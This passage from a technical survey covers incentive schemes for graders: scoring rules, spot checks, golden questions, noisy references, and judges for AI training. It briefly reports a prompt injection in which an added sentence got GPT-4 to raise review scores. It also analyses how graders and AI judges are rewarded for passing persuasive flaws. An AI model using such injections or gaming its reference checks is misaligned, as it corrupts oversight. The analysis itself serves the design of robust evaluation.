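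A more serious limitation is the assumption that a check either settles its criterion or reveals nothing. If each of three verdicts is right 90% of the time, all three are right only 73% of the time, so a careful grader would often earn nothing under a rule that requires three correct verdicts. Inconclusive checks also limit what any rule can achieve. Suppose each check has a 1% chance of settling its criterion and takes half the maximum effort that a rule for one criterion could motivate. A threshold rule can then motivate at least 50 checks. If each check instead moves the grader's belief from 50% to either 49.5% or 50.5%, Hartline and colleagues' bound implies that no rule can motivate more than four checks, even though the strongest possible incentive for a single criterion is the same in both cases.

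### Turning written reviews into reports

Graders often write comments instead of filling in probabilities. *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) uses a language model to turn these comments into reports that a proper rule can score. It tests the method on peer grading, with the instructor's review of each submission as the right answer.

1. The language model reads the instructor's reviews of all submissions for one homework problem and lists the points they make, such as "the base case is correct".
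2. It marks whether each instructor review agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't mention it. The frequencies of these marks give the priors.
3. It marks each student review in the same way, with silence counted as "don't know".
4. A V-shaped rule scores the student's marks against the instructor's marks for the same submission.

A reviewer can comment on some points, such as a submission's length, without really checking the submission. Wu and Hartline therefore also try a version that scores only the two topics with the most points, assuming these take the most work to review. This is a crude test, since a topic could have many points and still be easy to review.

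They tried the method with GPT-4 on 628 reviews from two undergraduate algorithms classes and a graduate class in mechanism design. They ranked students by their average score over the term and compared this ranking with two others, one based on the instructor's scores for the written reviews and one based on overall course grades. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Each table cell gives the results for the two algorithms classes, then the mechanism design class.

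| Score | Correlation with instructor's scores | Correlation with course grades |
|---|---|---|
| ElicitationGPT, two largest topics | 0.65, 0.65, 0.63 | 0.65, 0.63, 0.59 |
| ElicitationGPT, max-over-separate within each topic | 0.58, 0.33, 0.61 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.77 |
| GPT-4 asked directly for a score | 0.84, 0.73, 0.43 | 0.58, 0.46, 0.43 |
| Quadratic rule on students' numerical marks | 0.74, 0.74, 0.32 | 0.31, 0.42, −0.19 |
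| Instructor's scores for written reviews | – | 0.55, 0.48, 0.47 |

Wu and Hartline conclude that the two-topic version is the most consistent and may be less noisy than the instructor. The evidence for this is weak because the classes had only 23, 24 and 12 students, the two-topic version was one of four they tried, and the course grades partly depend on the peer reviews. The result also depends heavily on the language model. With GPT-3.5, the two-topic version's correlation with the instructor's scores fell from 0.65 to 0.18 in one algorithms class and to 0.11 in the other, mainly because the model summarised the reviews badly.

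The max-over-separate rule can also be unfair. A student who reviews four criteria well but gets the fifth badly wrong can lose most of the reward if the fifth is the one scored. When Wu and Hartline applied the rule to students' numerical marks, its scores correlated with the instructor's scores for those marks at 0.44 and 0.49 in the two algorithms classes, compared with 0.84 and 0.72 for the average quadratic score.

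Asking GPT-4 directly for a score worked well in the algorithms classes, but the scores were easy to manipulate. Wu and Hartline added a sentence to each student review telling the model to score it slightly higher. Scores rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt included a warning about such tricks.

### What happens when the language model misreads a review

Wu and Hartline prove that a reviewer does best by writing what they believe, assuming that the language model reads everything correctly and that the reviewer either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing beyond the prior. The second assumption fits a reviewer who notices a missing base case better than one who only suspects an error. A grader who is right only 69% of the time when flagging an error would often want to write "probably wrong", but none of the three marks can express that.

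*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) states a weaker condition. Honest writing is still the best policy if the model reads the instructor's reviews correctly and misreads the student's view on any point less than half the time. Such misreadings do shrink the incentive to check. Under the V-shaped rule, a model that reverses one verdict in ten removes a fifth of the incentive, so an incentive of 0.16 would fall to 0.128. Badly chosen summary points don't reward lying, but they can reward comments on things that don't matter.

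However badly the model misreads students' reviews, a reviewer who hasn't looked at the submission can't expect to earn more than by writing "I don't know". The model can only turn what the reviewer writes, including any hidden instructions, into a set of marks, and marks chosen without seeing the submission can't score higher on average than reporting the prior. This guarantee doesn't cover someone who has skimmed the submission and knows which phrases the model tends to misread.

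### Fitting the rule to an instructor's preferences

A proper rule can still score reviews differently from the instructor. Lu and colleagues address this with the Aligned Scoring Rule, which gives each summary point its own set of scores. Each point can receive one of three marks and has one of two true values, so it needs six scores. An algorithm chooses them to bring the total score as close as possible to the instructor's, while keeping the rule proper and the total under the cap.

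They used the reviews of 22 assignments from the same two algorithms classes, with Gemini 2.5 models as the reader. This time they compared scores for individual reviews, not term averages. The table shows how closely each rule matched the instructor's scores, which run from 0 to 10.

| Rule | Mean squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned Scoring Rule | 1.73 | 0.72 |
| Same score for every review | 3.74 | – |
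| ElicitationGPT, average of V-shaped scores | 9.54 | 0.29 |
| ElicitationGPT, max-over-separate | 18.36 | 0.21 |

The fitted rule was typically off by about 1.3 points out of 10. Results were similar when Lu and colleagues fitted the rule to scores from a language model instead, with a correlation of 0.71. In their example assignment, the fitted rule gave weight to whether the algorithm's logic was correct and almost none to whether the submission was well structured.

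The comparison favors the fitted rule, because neither version of ElicitationGPT was fitted to the instructor's scores. Each assignment also has its own summary points and only about 23 reviews, so a rule with six fitted payments per point could easily overfit those reviews.

Matching the instructor's scores is also a different goal from making reviewers careful. Giving every review the same score matches the instructor's scores better, by squared error, than either version of ElicitationGPT does, but it gives students no reason to read the submission. The Aligned Scoring Rule adds up separate scores because a max-over-separate rule would be much harder to fit, so its incentives can be as weak as those of other sums. Both studies scored reviews students had already written, so neither shows whether students would check more carefully if their marks depended on these rules.

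## Spot checks and questions with known answers

The effort incentive of 0.16 in the running example depends on the designer learning the truth about every answer, but a designer can usually do that for only a sample of items. In a spot check, the grader reports first, then the designer picks items at random and has someone trustworthy work out the answers. A golden question is an item whose answer the designer already knows, mixed in with ordinary items. Both methods give the designer a reference verdict, the answer used to score the grader's report.

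*Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes peer-grading software that relies on spot checks. In each one, a teaching assistant grades an assignment with the rubric the students used, then marks each student's review of it on a 10-point scale. The instructor sets the number of spot checks, and the software assigns them at random by default. A spot check takes an assistant longer than a review takes a student, so an instructor can't request many.

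### What sampling does to the incentive

Suppose the designer spot-checks a share r of the items and pays nothing for the rest. The grader has to decide how carefully to work before knowing which items the designer will pick, so the effort incentive is r times what it would be with full checking. At a rate of 5%, the incentive in the running example falls from 0.16 to 0.008. To restore it, the designer has to raise the payment cap twentyfold. For a check that costs a rater 5 cents, the V-shaped rule's cap rises from about 31 cents to $6.25.

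Average pay stays the same, because payments are twenty times as large but arrive one twentieth as often. A careful grader who judges 100 items a week still earns 36 units on average, but the typical swing from week to week rises from about 3 units to about 21. A grader who dislikes that much uncertainty will want higher average pay.

The calculation assumes that every item is equally likely to be checked. In *Mechanical TA 2*, assistants can also browse the assignments and choose some to check based on who reviewed them, what grade they got or how much the reviewers disagreed. That may be a good way to find mistakes, but students who know that disagreement makes a check more likely have a reason to guess what the other reviewers will write.

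The grader must also be unable to tell which items count. If a grader can identify the five golden questions among 100 items, it can check those five, skip the other 95 and collect full pay. A grader who can only rule out 80 of the 100 items still has no reason to read those 80. Spot checks avoid this problem because the items are picked only after the grader reports. Golden questions are more vulnerable, especially if the designer reuses them, because workers can compare the items they were given. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* cites an attack of this kind that Checco, Bates and Demartini published in 2018.

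### Whether the designer carries out the checks

Graders respond to the audit rate they expect, which may be lower than the rate the designer announced. Once the reports are in, further checking can't make the reports more careful, so a designer who believes that most graders did their work will be tempted to skip the checks and save the money.

In *Audit the Auditors*, Gao, Lu and Yang (2026) study this temptation in accounting. American audit firms reviewed one another's work until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved oversight of public-company audits to an independent board. The board's inspectors fix their procedures and resources in advance, whereas peer reviewers rely more on professional judgement about which audits look deficient.

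In the model, a project is good or bad with equal probability. The auditor chooses a level of effort, which is the probability of recognising a bad project. A bad project that the auditor misses gets a clean report. An overseer can then verify clean reports. If verification exposes a bad project, the auditor pays a penalty and the overseer avoids a loss. Under commitment, the overseer fixes the verification rate before the auditor starts work. Under discretion, the overseer decides how much to verify after seeing the clean report and a private hint about the project.

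The results depend on two ratios: the auditor's penalty relative to the cost of effort, and the overseer's potential loss relative to the cost of verification. The table gives the model's solution when both ratios are 0.8.

| Overseer | Bad projects the auditor catches | Wrong clean reports the overseer catches | Projects that are bad and slip past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits in advance | 19% | 48% | 21% |
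| Decides afterwards, no hint | 15% | 37% | 27% |
| Decides afterwards, perfect hint | 32% | 80% | 7% |

Once the reports were in, an overseer who had announced a verification rate of 48% would do better to verify only 36% of clean reports. An auditor who expects the overseer to do this will work less.

Gao and colleagues prove that discretion is better for the overseer than commitment only when the hint is informative enough. In an example where the hint either reveals the truth or reveals nothing, the overseer prefers discretion once the probability of revealing the truth exceeds about 5%. But discretion lets fewer bad projects through than commitment only once that probability exceeds about 27%. Between those two figures, the overseer does better with discretion even though more bad projects get through, because the savings on verification outweigh its losses from those projects. That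 gap matters if the people harmed by a missed flaw aren't the ones paying for the checks.

Commitment becomes more attractive as verification gets more expensive or as auditors respond more strongly to penalties. When the penalty is larger, an overseer with discretion verifies less, assuming that the auditor will now be careful, while a committed overseer verifies more, because each check now has a larger effect on the auditor. Commitment helps most when a designer gets reference verdicts from scarce experts. Software that draws the sample and assigns the checks automatically probably makes the commitment easier to keep, although someone still has to pay the experts.

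### Checking some verdicts more often than others

A fixed audit rate does not depend on what the grader reported. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) examines whether an instructor could make fewer checks by letting the rate depend on the reported grade. In its model, a student who is spot-checked and agrees with the teaching assistant earns R, and any other student earns nothing. Careful grading reduces the student's payoff by c.

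The designer has to make careful work better than two lazy strategies, which in the running example are calling everything "sound" and calling everything "flawed". The smallest audit rates that achieve this are:

rate for "sound" = (c/R) ÷ [P(alarm | flawed) − P(alarm)]

rate for "flawed" = (c/R) ÷ [P(no alarm | sound) − P(no alarm)]

Suppose a careful check costs 4% of R and the reference verdicts are always right. The designer then has to audit 0.04/(0.90 − 0.26) = 6.25% of "sound" verdicts and 0.04/(0.90 − 0.74) = 25% of "flawed" ones. The table compares this with two fixed-rate schemes.

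| Scheme | "Flawed" verdicts audited | "Sound" verdicts audited | All items audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate, R for any correct verdict | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Fixed rate, V-shaped payments up to R | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Rate depends on the verdict, R for any correct verdict | 25% | 6.25% | 11% |

The V-shaped rule pays four times as much for a correct "flawed" verdict as for a correct "sound" one. With equal payments, auditing "flawed" verdicts four times as often has the same effect on the grader's expected reward, and the designer can skip audits that would have led only to small payments. This report-sensitive scheme can motivate checks that cost up to 0.16R, whereas a fixed audit rate with equal payments fails above 0.10R, even when the designer audits every verdict.

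*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* assumes that assistants make mistakes too. If assistants are right 90% of the time, as the students are in this example, the share of items audited falls from 50% to 15%.

Auditing alarms more often than passes discourages lazy grading because each audit gives the grader a chance to get paid. A lazy grader who calls everything "sound" is rarely audited and so rarely gets that chance.

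The pattern reverses if the grader is paid by default and can only lose money in an audit. Alice Gao and colleagues proposed a fixed-rate scheme of this type in 2016. As *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* describes it, unchecked students get an unconditional reward and checked students lose out if they disagree with the assistant. If the designer instead varies the audit rate by verdict, the same calculation gives 25% for "sound" verdicts and 6.25% for "flawed" ones. The designer then audits 20% of all items, and a careful grader earns 0.99R per item on average, compared with 0.09R in the scheme where only audited graders earn anything. Most of the extra money gains the designer nothing, but the grader's income is much steadier.

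*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking* proves that when several graders judge the same item, the cheapest scheme bases each grader's audit rate only on that grader's own report. The designer must therefore sometimes leave one grader's "sound" verdict unaudited, even though the assistant has already worked out the answer because another grader raised an alarm. This is another promise that a designer may find hard to keep, but using the answer for everyone would pay graders for "sound" verdicts more often and make it more profitable to pass every item without reading it.

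The guarantee is strong because careful and honest work is each grader's best choice whatever the other graders do. But the designer needs to know the base error rate, how accurate a careful check is and how much effort it takes. The theory also covers only yes/no grades.

### Pooling many answers into one bonus

Designers often combine the results of many audited items into a single decision, such as whether a grader is accurate enough to earn a bonus. Suppose a designer tests graders on 50 golden questions that resemble the ordinary items, and pays a bonus B for at least 43 correct verdicts. A careful grader, who is right 90% of the time, gets the bonus with probability 88%. A grader who passes every item without reading it is right 80% of the time and gets the bonus with probability 19%. The difference in expected pay, which is the effort incentive, is 0.69B. If the designer instead paid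 B times the share of correct verdicts, the incentive would be only 0.10B.

A tournament is another way to keep payments bounded. Suppose two graders each have 50 audited items, and the one with more correct verdicts wins a prize. If both are careful, each wins half the time. If one stops checking, that grader wins about 8% of the time, so the incentive to check is about 0.42 of the prize. The designer knows the total payment in advance and doesn't have to guess a fair pass mark, which helps when a week's items are unusually hard. But if both graders agree to stop checking, each still wins half the time and saves the effort.

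These calculations assume that a grader checks everything or nothing. A grader who can skip some items will aim for the pass mark, which is easier to do on a longer test. Suppose checking every item takes effort that the grader values at 0.4B. With 50 golden questions, the grader does best by checking everything, because luck affects the score so much that every bit of extra accuracy improves the chance of passing. With 500 golden questions and the same pass mark of 86%, the grader can skip about 12% of the items and still get the bonus about 98% of the time. The designer could raise the pass mark, but then a careful grader will sometimes miss it through bad luck.

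*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* works out how much of this problem remains as the test gets longer. An annotator chooses a commitment level θ, which is hidden from the company. The company computes the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ, the level that makes the annotator's answers to n golden questions most probable. It pays a base wage, plus a bonus W if the estimate is at least a threshold τ.

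When the scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1, the bonus makes a little extra commitment worth

W × √(n/2π) × exp(−n(θ − τ)²/2)

As a function of θ, this value is a bell curve centred on the threshold, and it gets taller and narrower as n grows. The annotator raises θ until this value no longer outweighs the extra effort. They stop slightly above the threshold, at a distance roughly proportional to √(log n/n), where the probability of missing the bonus is of the order of 1/√(n log n).

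As the company adds questions, the test becomes more accurate and the annotator adjusts their commitment in response. The probability of a wrong result therefore falls much more slowly than the exponential rate that would apply if commitment were fixed. The paper proves the same slower rate for a broad class of score distributions and shows that, in the worst case, no other pass/fail bonus that leads to the ideal commitment level can improve on it.

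The remaining risk costs the company money because the model assumes annotators dislike uncertain pay. If they cared only about average pay and payments could be any size, a single golden question would be enough. For the same reason, raising the cap twentyfold can fully compensate for a 5% audit rate in theory but may fail with real people.

### A bonus or pay by the share correct

Liu and colleagues compare the pass/fail bonus with pay that rises in proportion to the share of audited items the annotator gets right. They measure how much worse off the company is under each scheme than in the first-best, where it controls the annotator's care directly. This shortfall shrinks like 1/n with proportional pay and like 1/√(n log n) with a bonus, where n is the number of audited items. Going from 100 audited items to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall to about a quarter under proportional pay, but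 only to a little under half with a bonus. They also prove that no contract can shrink the shortfall faster than 1/n.

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) had earlier favoured the bonus. They assumed that a worker chooses from a short list of effort levels, such as careful or careless. The company can then distinguish the levels almost perfectly with a long test, and the shortfall from the bonus shrinks exponentially as the test gets longer. But if the worker can choose any level, the company has to distinguish full care from very slightly less, which no test does well. Liu and colleagues consider the second assumption more realistic for annotation, where someone can always skip one more item.

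Their result is for large samples, so it is little help in choosing a contract when only 20 items are audited. It also assumes that the range of possible wages is wide enough. In the example with 50 golden questions, proportional pay gives an effort incentive of 0.10B and the bonus gives 0.69B, so a designer with a tight cap on pay may have to use the bonus even though it is riskier for the grader. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* adds that a bonus gives the company clearer control, because annotators know from the pass mark what quality the company expects.

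### Choosing the golden questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* derives two criteria for golden questions from its model. The answer should be nearly certain, because an attentive annotator can reasonably disagree with the answer key on a debatable question. The format should match that of the ordinary items, since otherwise annotators can recognize the golden questions and save their effort for those. The paper recommends using a few dozen to a hundred golden questions.

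The company can find questions with known answers cheaply by using a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. The company picks the pairs on which the model is most confident, and experts can then remove the bad ones. On most of six preference datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded preference in more than 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs.

The two criteria conflict. Pairs with a nearly certain answer are probably easier than the rest, so an annotator may get them right at a glance. A perfect score shows that the annotator looked at the answers, but not that they would check a difficult comparison carefully.

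The paper's experiment compared golden questions with a common survey technique, the instructed attention check, which tells participants which option to select. Ninety people recruited on Prolific, a website for finding research participants, each compared nine pairs of answers and chose the safer answer in each pair. Their choices on two of the pairs determined whether they got a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, these two pairs were ordinary-looking golden questions. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to choose. The table gives the average accuracy on the other seven pairs.

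| Type of test question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The golden questions separated good annotators from bad ones a little better, but the difference between the two gaps is only about 4 percentage points. Even if half of each group had passed and every answer were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Because everyone in the experiment could earn the bonus, the results are evidence of how well the questions sort annotators, but not of whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

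### Expert labels or the annotator's own second answer

When people can reasonably disagree about which answer is better, even an expert's label is a weak reference verdict. Liu and colleagues measure this weakness for an annotator who judges a share η of the items carefully and picks at random on the rest. The annotator agrees with the expert on an item with probability (1 + kη)/2, where k is close to 1 if almost everyone prefers the same answer and close to 0 if opinion is evenly split.

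Suppose 70% of people, experts included, would prefer the first answer. Then k is 0.16, and a perfectly careful annotator agrees with the expert 58% of the time, compared with 50% for someone flipping a coin. The company needs many expert labels to tell the two apart, and even more to notice that an annotator is skipping one item in five. On three of the four preference datasets Liu and colleagues examined, reducing the error to a reasonable level would take between 100 and 500 expert labels per annotator, even with an ideal test. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, the company might as well pay the experts to do a good part of the labelling.

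Their alternative is self-consistency monitoring, in which the company shows the annotator some pairs twice and counts how often the two answers match. A careful annotator usually has the same preference both times, whatever other people think. If careful annotators contradict themselves on 1% of repeated pairs, k rises to 0.98. For an annotator who is careful on 80% of items, each repeated pair then carries nearly a hundred times as much information about care as one expert label in the 70% example.

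The better signal also makes incentives cheaper. For an annotator who cares only about average pay, the gap between the wage for no agreement and the wage for full agreement must be 2/k times the marginal cost of effort. That multiple is 12.5 with the expert labels and about 2 with the repeated pairs. In simulations based on the four datasets, Liu and colleagues found that self-consistency generally brought the company closer to the first-best than expert labels did, and that its advantage was largest on the dataset where opinion was most evenly split.

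All of this relies on careless annotators choosing at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer, or always the first one, is consistent without reading anything, and a bonus for consistency gives careless annotators a reason to do this. In the running example, a grader who passes everything unread agrees with itself 100% of the time. A careful grader who is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes each time it grades, agrees with itself only 82% of the time, so the bonus would go to the grader who read nothing.

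## When the revealed answer is wrong, late or depends on the verdict

Reference verdicts usually come from experts, teaching assistants or other models, all of which make mistakes. Some verdicts take months to arrive, and others never do because the grader's own report determines which answers anyone rechecks. A designer can correct for random mistakes and for many missing verdicts, but mistakes that the reference shares with the grader are much harder to correct for.

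### Random errors in the reference

Suppose the reference labels 20% of flawed answers sound and 10% of sound answers flawed. Under a strictly proper rule, the grader then does best by predicting the reference label instead of the truth. After an alarm, the grader puts the chance that the answer is flawed at 69.2%, but the chance that the reference labels it flawed at only 58.5%, so it reports 58.5%. After a check with no alarm, it reports 11.9% instead of 2.7%, the chance that the answer is flawed.

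Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, remove this distortion by adjusting the payments. Let e1 be the probability that the reference calls a flawed answer sound, and e0 the probability that it calls a sound answer flawed. For a given report, let S₁ be the proper score if the answer is flawed and S₀ the score if it is sound. The designer pays

reference says "flawed": [(1 − e0)S₁ − e1S₀] ÷ (1 − e0 − e1)

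reference says "sound": [(1 − e1)S₀ − e0S₁] ÷ (1 − e0 − e1)

To verify the correction, weight each payment by how often the reference gives that verdict. Leaving out the common divisor, the averages are

flawed answer: (1 − e1)[(1 − e0)S₁ − e1S₀] + e1[(1 − e1)S₀ − e0S₁] = (1 − e0 − e1)S₁

sound answer: e0[(1 − e0)S₁ − e1S₀] + (1 − e0)[(1 − e1)S₀ − e0S₁] = (1 − e0 − e1)S₀

Dividing by 1 − e0 − e1 leaves exactly the score the grader would have earned against the truth. The grader can report its belief about the answer without knowing how often the reference is wrong.

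The correction also widens the gap between the two possible payments for any report by a factor of 1/(1 − e0 − e1), which is 1.43 in this example. Under the V-shaped rule, a verdict of "flawed" now earns 1.29 if the reference agrees and loses 0.14 if it doesn't. To fit the payments between 0 and a cap of 1, the designer has to shrink them all, which lowers the effort incentive from 0.16 to 0.112. If both error rates were 45%, the factor would be 10. At 50% each, the reference is no better than a coin flip, and no formula can correct for its errors.

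A designer who only needs a pass-or-fail judgment can do slightly better without the correction. The reference labels 24% of all answers as flawed, and a V-shaped rule with its kink at that rate gives an incentive of 0.118.

Either way, the designer needs to know the error rates. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows how to estimate them from agreement alone. Suppose three reviewers judge every item, each with the error rates above. A randomly chosen reviewer says "flawed" on 24% of items, two randomly chosen reviewers both say it on 13.6%, and all three say it on 10.3%. Only one combination of base error rate, e0 and e1 produces these three figures, provided the designer knows whether flawed answers are the minority. The method needs many items and reviewers who make mistakes independently.

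*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to training models that solve maths problems. A program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Such programs often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 38% of the rejected responses were correct. They also devised a second correction that needs only the rate of wrongful rejections. On maths tests, both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training with error-free rewards. The second was more stable when errors were frequent.

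Their training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), can cancel the first correction. It compares several answers to the same problem by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the spread, which undoes any change that only shifts and rescales a pass/fail reward. Cai and colleagues therefore skip that step and use the corrected values directly in the update. If a designer trains an AI grader with GRPO, the same step would cancel any weight that multiplies all the scores on one item.

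### When the same answer fools the grader and the reference

The surrogate correction works only if, among answers with the same true label, the reference's mistakes are unrelated to what the grader sees. An expert's occasional misclicks meet this condition. It fails when the expert falls for confident writing, because the grader can also see which answers are confidently written.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are flawed, and 100 of those contain a persuasive argument that the reference always accepts. The reference judges everything else correctly, so e1 is 50% and e0 is zero. The table compares three graders under the V-shaped rule. The first two make the same careful check, which is right 90% of the time on both kinds of flawed answer, but the second deliberately passes the persuasive ones. The third only skims and forms the same impressions as the reference.

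| Grader | Flawed answers rejected | Average score against the truth | Average score against the reference | Same, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 90% | 0.360 | 0.273 | 0.360 |
| Careful, passes persuasive flaws | 45% | 0.270 | 0.295 | 0.383 |
| Skims like the reference | 50% | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0.425 |

The correction gives the honest grader exactly the right average score, but the other two still score higher, and the skimming grader, who does the least work, scores highest. When the reference confirms a flaw, the corrected score is 2, to make up for the flaws it fails to confirm. That doesn't help a grader who can tell which flaws the reference will miss. Such a grader scores 0 for reporting a persuasive flaw and 0.25 for passing it.

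Agreement among reviewers can't reveal the problem, because three reviewers who all accept the same persuasive arguments will agree on every item. Unless the designer has another estimate of the base error rate, the method of Liu and Chen will then estimate that none of them ever makes a mistake. Liu, Wang and Chen assume that reviewers share no side information of this kind, and say that if they did, no mechanism could guarantee honest predictions without access to the truth.

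Model judges make mistakes that depend on the wording of an answer. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which the judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began by announcing a step-by-step solution. If the designer uses such a judge as the reference and it accepts a wrong answer, a grader who reports the error will lose reward.

This is the hard case for AI work that the designer can't judge. A designer can run a short program on test inputs, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. For a long proof or a research plan, the reference may be only an expert's or another model's impression. Training on the resulting verdicts then increases the share of flaws that the reference misses, because it removes the flaws the reference detects and leaves the others. In the example above, if training eliminates 80 of the 100 plain flaws and none of the persuasive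 ones, the reference's miss rate rises from 50% to 83%. The designer would need a better reference to measure that rate.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) gives a small demonstration of a search optimising programs against a wrong reference. In each run, one model wrote 96 programs in batches of eight, with each later batch starting from the two best programs so far. The score combined tests available to the search with a judge model's verdict. Gozel used hidden tests to find out which programs worked.

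In two runs with an ordinary judge on a task about merging intervals, 90 and 93 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. Gozel then had the judge solve the task first and compare each program with that solution. The judge's solution was correct, and high-scoring failures fell to zero in both runs. On a second task, about parsing durations, the judge's solution was wrong, and high-scoring failures rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. One of these runs ended with programs that passed 67% of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's solution, while the combined score was 0.99.

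Gozel ran only four tasks, two of which showed no such failures under any judge. The search also optimised the programs, not the judge, so a model trained as a grader might respond differently. The study also offers an easy precaution, which is to ask the judge to solve the tasks itself and test its solutions before relying on it. The more expensive judge solved the interval task in one of three attempts and a smaller model solved it in all three, so a stronger model is not always a safer reference. But the precaution requires trustworthy tests, which the designer lacks in the hard case.

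### When the designer reviews only flagged answers

To save time, a designer might review only the answers that the grader flags, but a grader who never flags anything would then never get a score. If the designer counts unreviewed passes as correct, a grader can collect full pay by passing every answer without reading it. If unreviewed passes earn nothing, a grader who flags everything earns more on average under the V-shaped rule (0.20) than a careful grader does (0.18).

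A fixed reward of 0.20 for each pass would partly solve the problem. The grader would then flag an answer only if it thought the chance of a flaw was above 20%, and careful checking would add 0.128 to its expected reward. But the designer would never find out how many flawed answers the grader had passed, and so couldn't tell a thorough grader from one that flags only the most obvious errors.

A better fix is to review each unflagged answer with a known probability ρ and divide its score by ρ. Unreviewed answers score 0, so an unflagged answer that would score S under full review still averages S. With ρ at 25%, every correct verdict that is reviewed scores 1, as in report-sensitive spot-checking, and the designer keeps the full effort incentive of 0.16 while reviewing only 44.5% of all answers.

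Lower review rates need larger payments. At a 5% review rate, a correct "sound" would have to earn 5 when reviewed. Shrinking all the payments to fit a cap of 1 would leave an incentive of only 0.032. Leaving out the weight would be worse, because a careful grader would average 0.189, less than the 0.20 a grader would get by flagging everything.

Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, faced the same problem with human forecasters, who predicted which social-science findings would hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. The project was part of a US defence research programme that covered about 3,000 publications but planned only about 250 replications. Forecasters who could guess which studies would be chosen had little reason to work on the rest. If the forecasts influenced the choice, a forecaster could also try to steer it towards studies where they expected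 a large payoff.

The proposed remedy is a decision market, which gives every study a known chance of selection and divides payoffs by that chance. The chances can differ between studies, as long as none is zero. Similarly, a designer can send suspicious answers to review more often than others without rewarding graders for influencing the selection.

Agarwal and colleagues propose random review for training a solver and an auditor together. A judge, which could be a person or a debate, reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share ρ of the others. The draw happens after the auditor has decided, and neither model can see it. If a review exposes a flaw the auditor missed, both models can lose reward.

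The protocol uses inverse weights to estimate the whole system's performance, but it doesn't specify any for the auditor's rewards, so the designer has to build them into the reward sizes. If ρ is 5%, the auditor's penalty for an exposed miss must be 20 times as large as it would be if the judge reviewed everything. Agarwal and colleagues warn that small values of ρ make the performance estimate noisy, and that the estimate reflects the judge's verdicts, which may differ from the truth. They also say the designer should never record an unreviewed answer as verified.

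Random review also doesn't guarantee the solver a reason to be right. Suppose the judge condemns 80% of the flawed answers it sees and 10% of the sound ones. If a bad auditor flags every sound answer and no flawed ones, and ρ is 5%, the solver loses reward on 10% of its sound answers but only 4% of its flawed ones.

Cai and colleagues use inverse weighting to estimate how often their checking program wrongly rejects an answer. They send a random share of the rejected answers to a small language model and divide the number it overturns by that share. If they send 10% and the model overturns 12, they estimate that the program wrongly rejected 120 answers. This treats the small model as correct, so it leaves out any mistakes the model shares with the program.

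### When the verdict decides which outcome occurs

Some outcomes can't be reviewed because they never happen. If a grader decides which of two programs a company will use, the company learns only how the chosen program performs. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome for a client who always follows the recommendation.

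An ordinary proper scoring rule can reward bad advice in this situation. Suppose one program has a 70% chance of working and the other has a 5% chance. Under the quadratic rule, an honest prediction has an expected score of 0.79 for the first program and 0.95 for the second, because near-certain failure is easier to predict. The grader therefore does best by recommending the second program and honestly giving it a 5% chance of working.

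Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this conflict is unavoidable for most predictions. A rule that never rewards a worse recommendation more than a better one can strictly reward honest predictions of only the recommended action's expected value to the client. Rewarding accurate predictions of anything else about the action's results, such as how much they might vary, would encourage the expert to recommend predictable actions.

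Their solution is to give or sell the expert shares in the result. In a simple version, the expert reports an expected value m and receives

m × y − m²/2

where y is the value that the client actually obtains. The expert has in effect bought m shares, each worth y, for a total price of m²/2. If the true expected value is μ, the best report is m = μ, and the expected reward is μ²/2. With y equal to 1 if the program works and 0 if it fails, that comes to 0.245 for the better program and 0.001 for the worse one. The grader now does best by recommending the better program and reporting a 70% chance of success.

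Shares can also motivate a grader to check, even if nobody learns whether rejected answers were sound. Suppose that releasing a sound answer is worth 1 to the designer, releasing a flawed one is worth −4, and rejecting an answer is worth 0. In the running example, a grader who doesn't check produces an average gain of 0, whether it passes everything or rejects everything. A careful grader produces an average gain of 0.64 per answer. If the grader has a one-fifth share, its payments span a range of 1, the same as under the usual cap, and its effort incentive is 0.128.

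But the incentive depends on the designer's own gains and losses. If the designer loses only 1 by releasing a flawed answer, passing everything already produces an average gain of 0.60, and careful checking raises it to 0.70. The largest share the cap allows is then one half, which gives an incentive of only 0.05. Unlike with the V-shaped rule, the designer can't just move the kink to the base error rate, because the grader would then reject answers the designer would prefer to release.

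Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the client won't commit to acting at random. A designer who can safely test a random sample of rejected programs can instead score the grader on that sample, weighting each score by the inverse of the program's chance of being tested. This works for a program that can run in isolation, but not for a decision that the designer can't undo.

### Late answers

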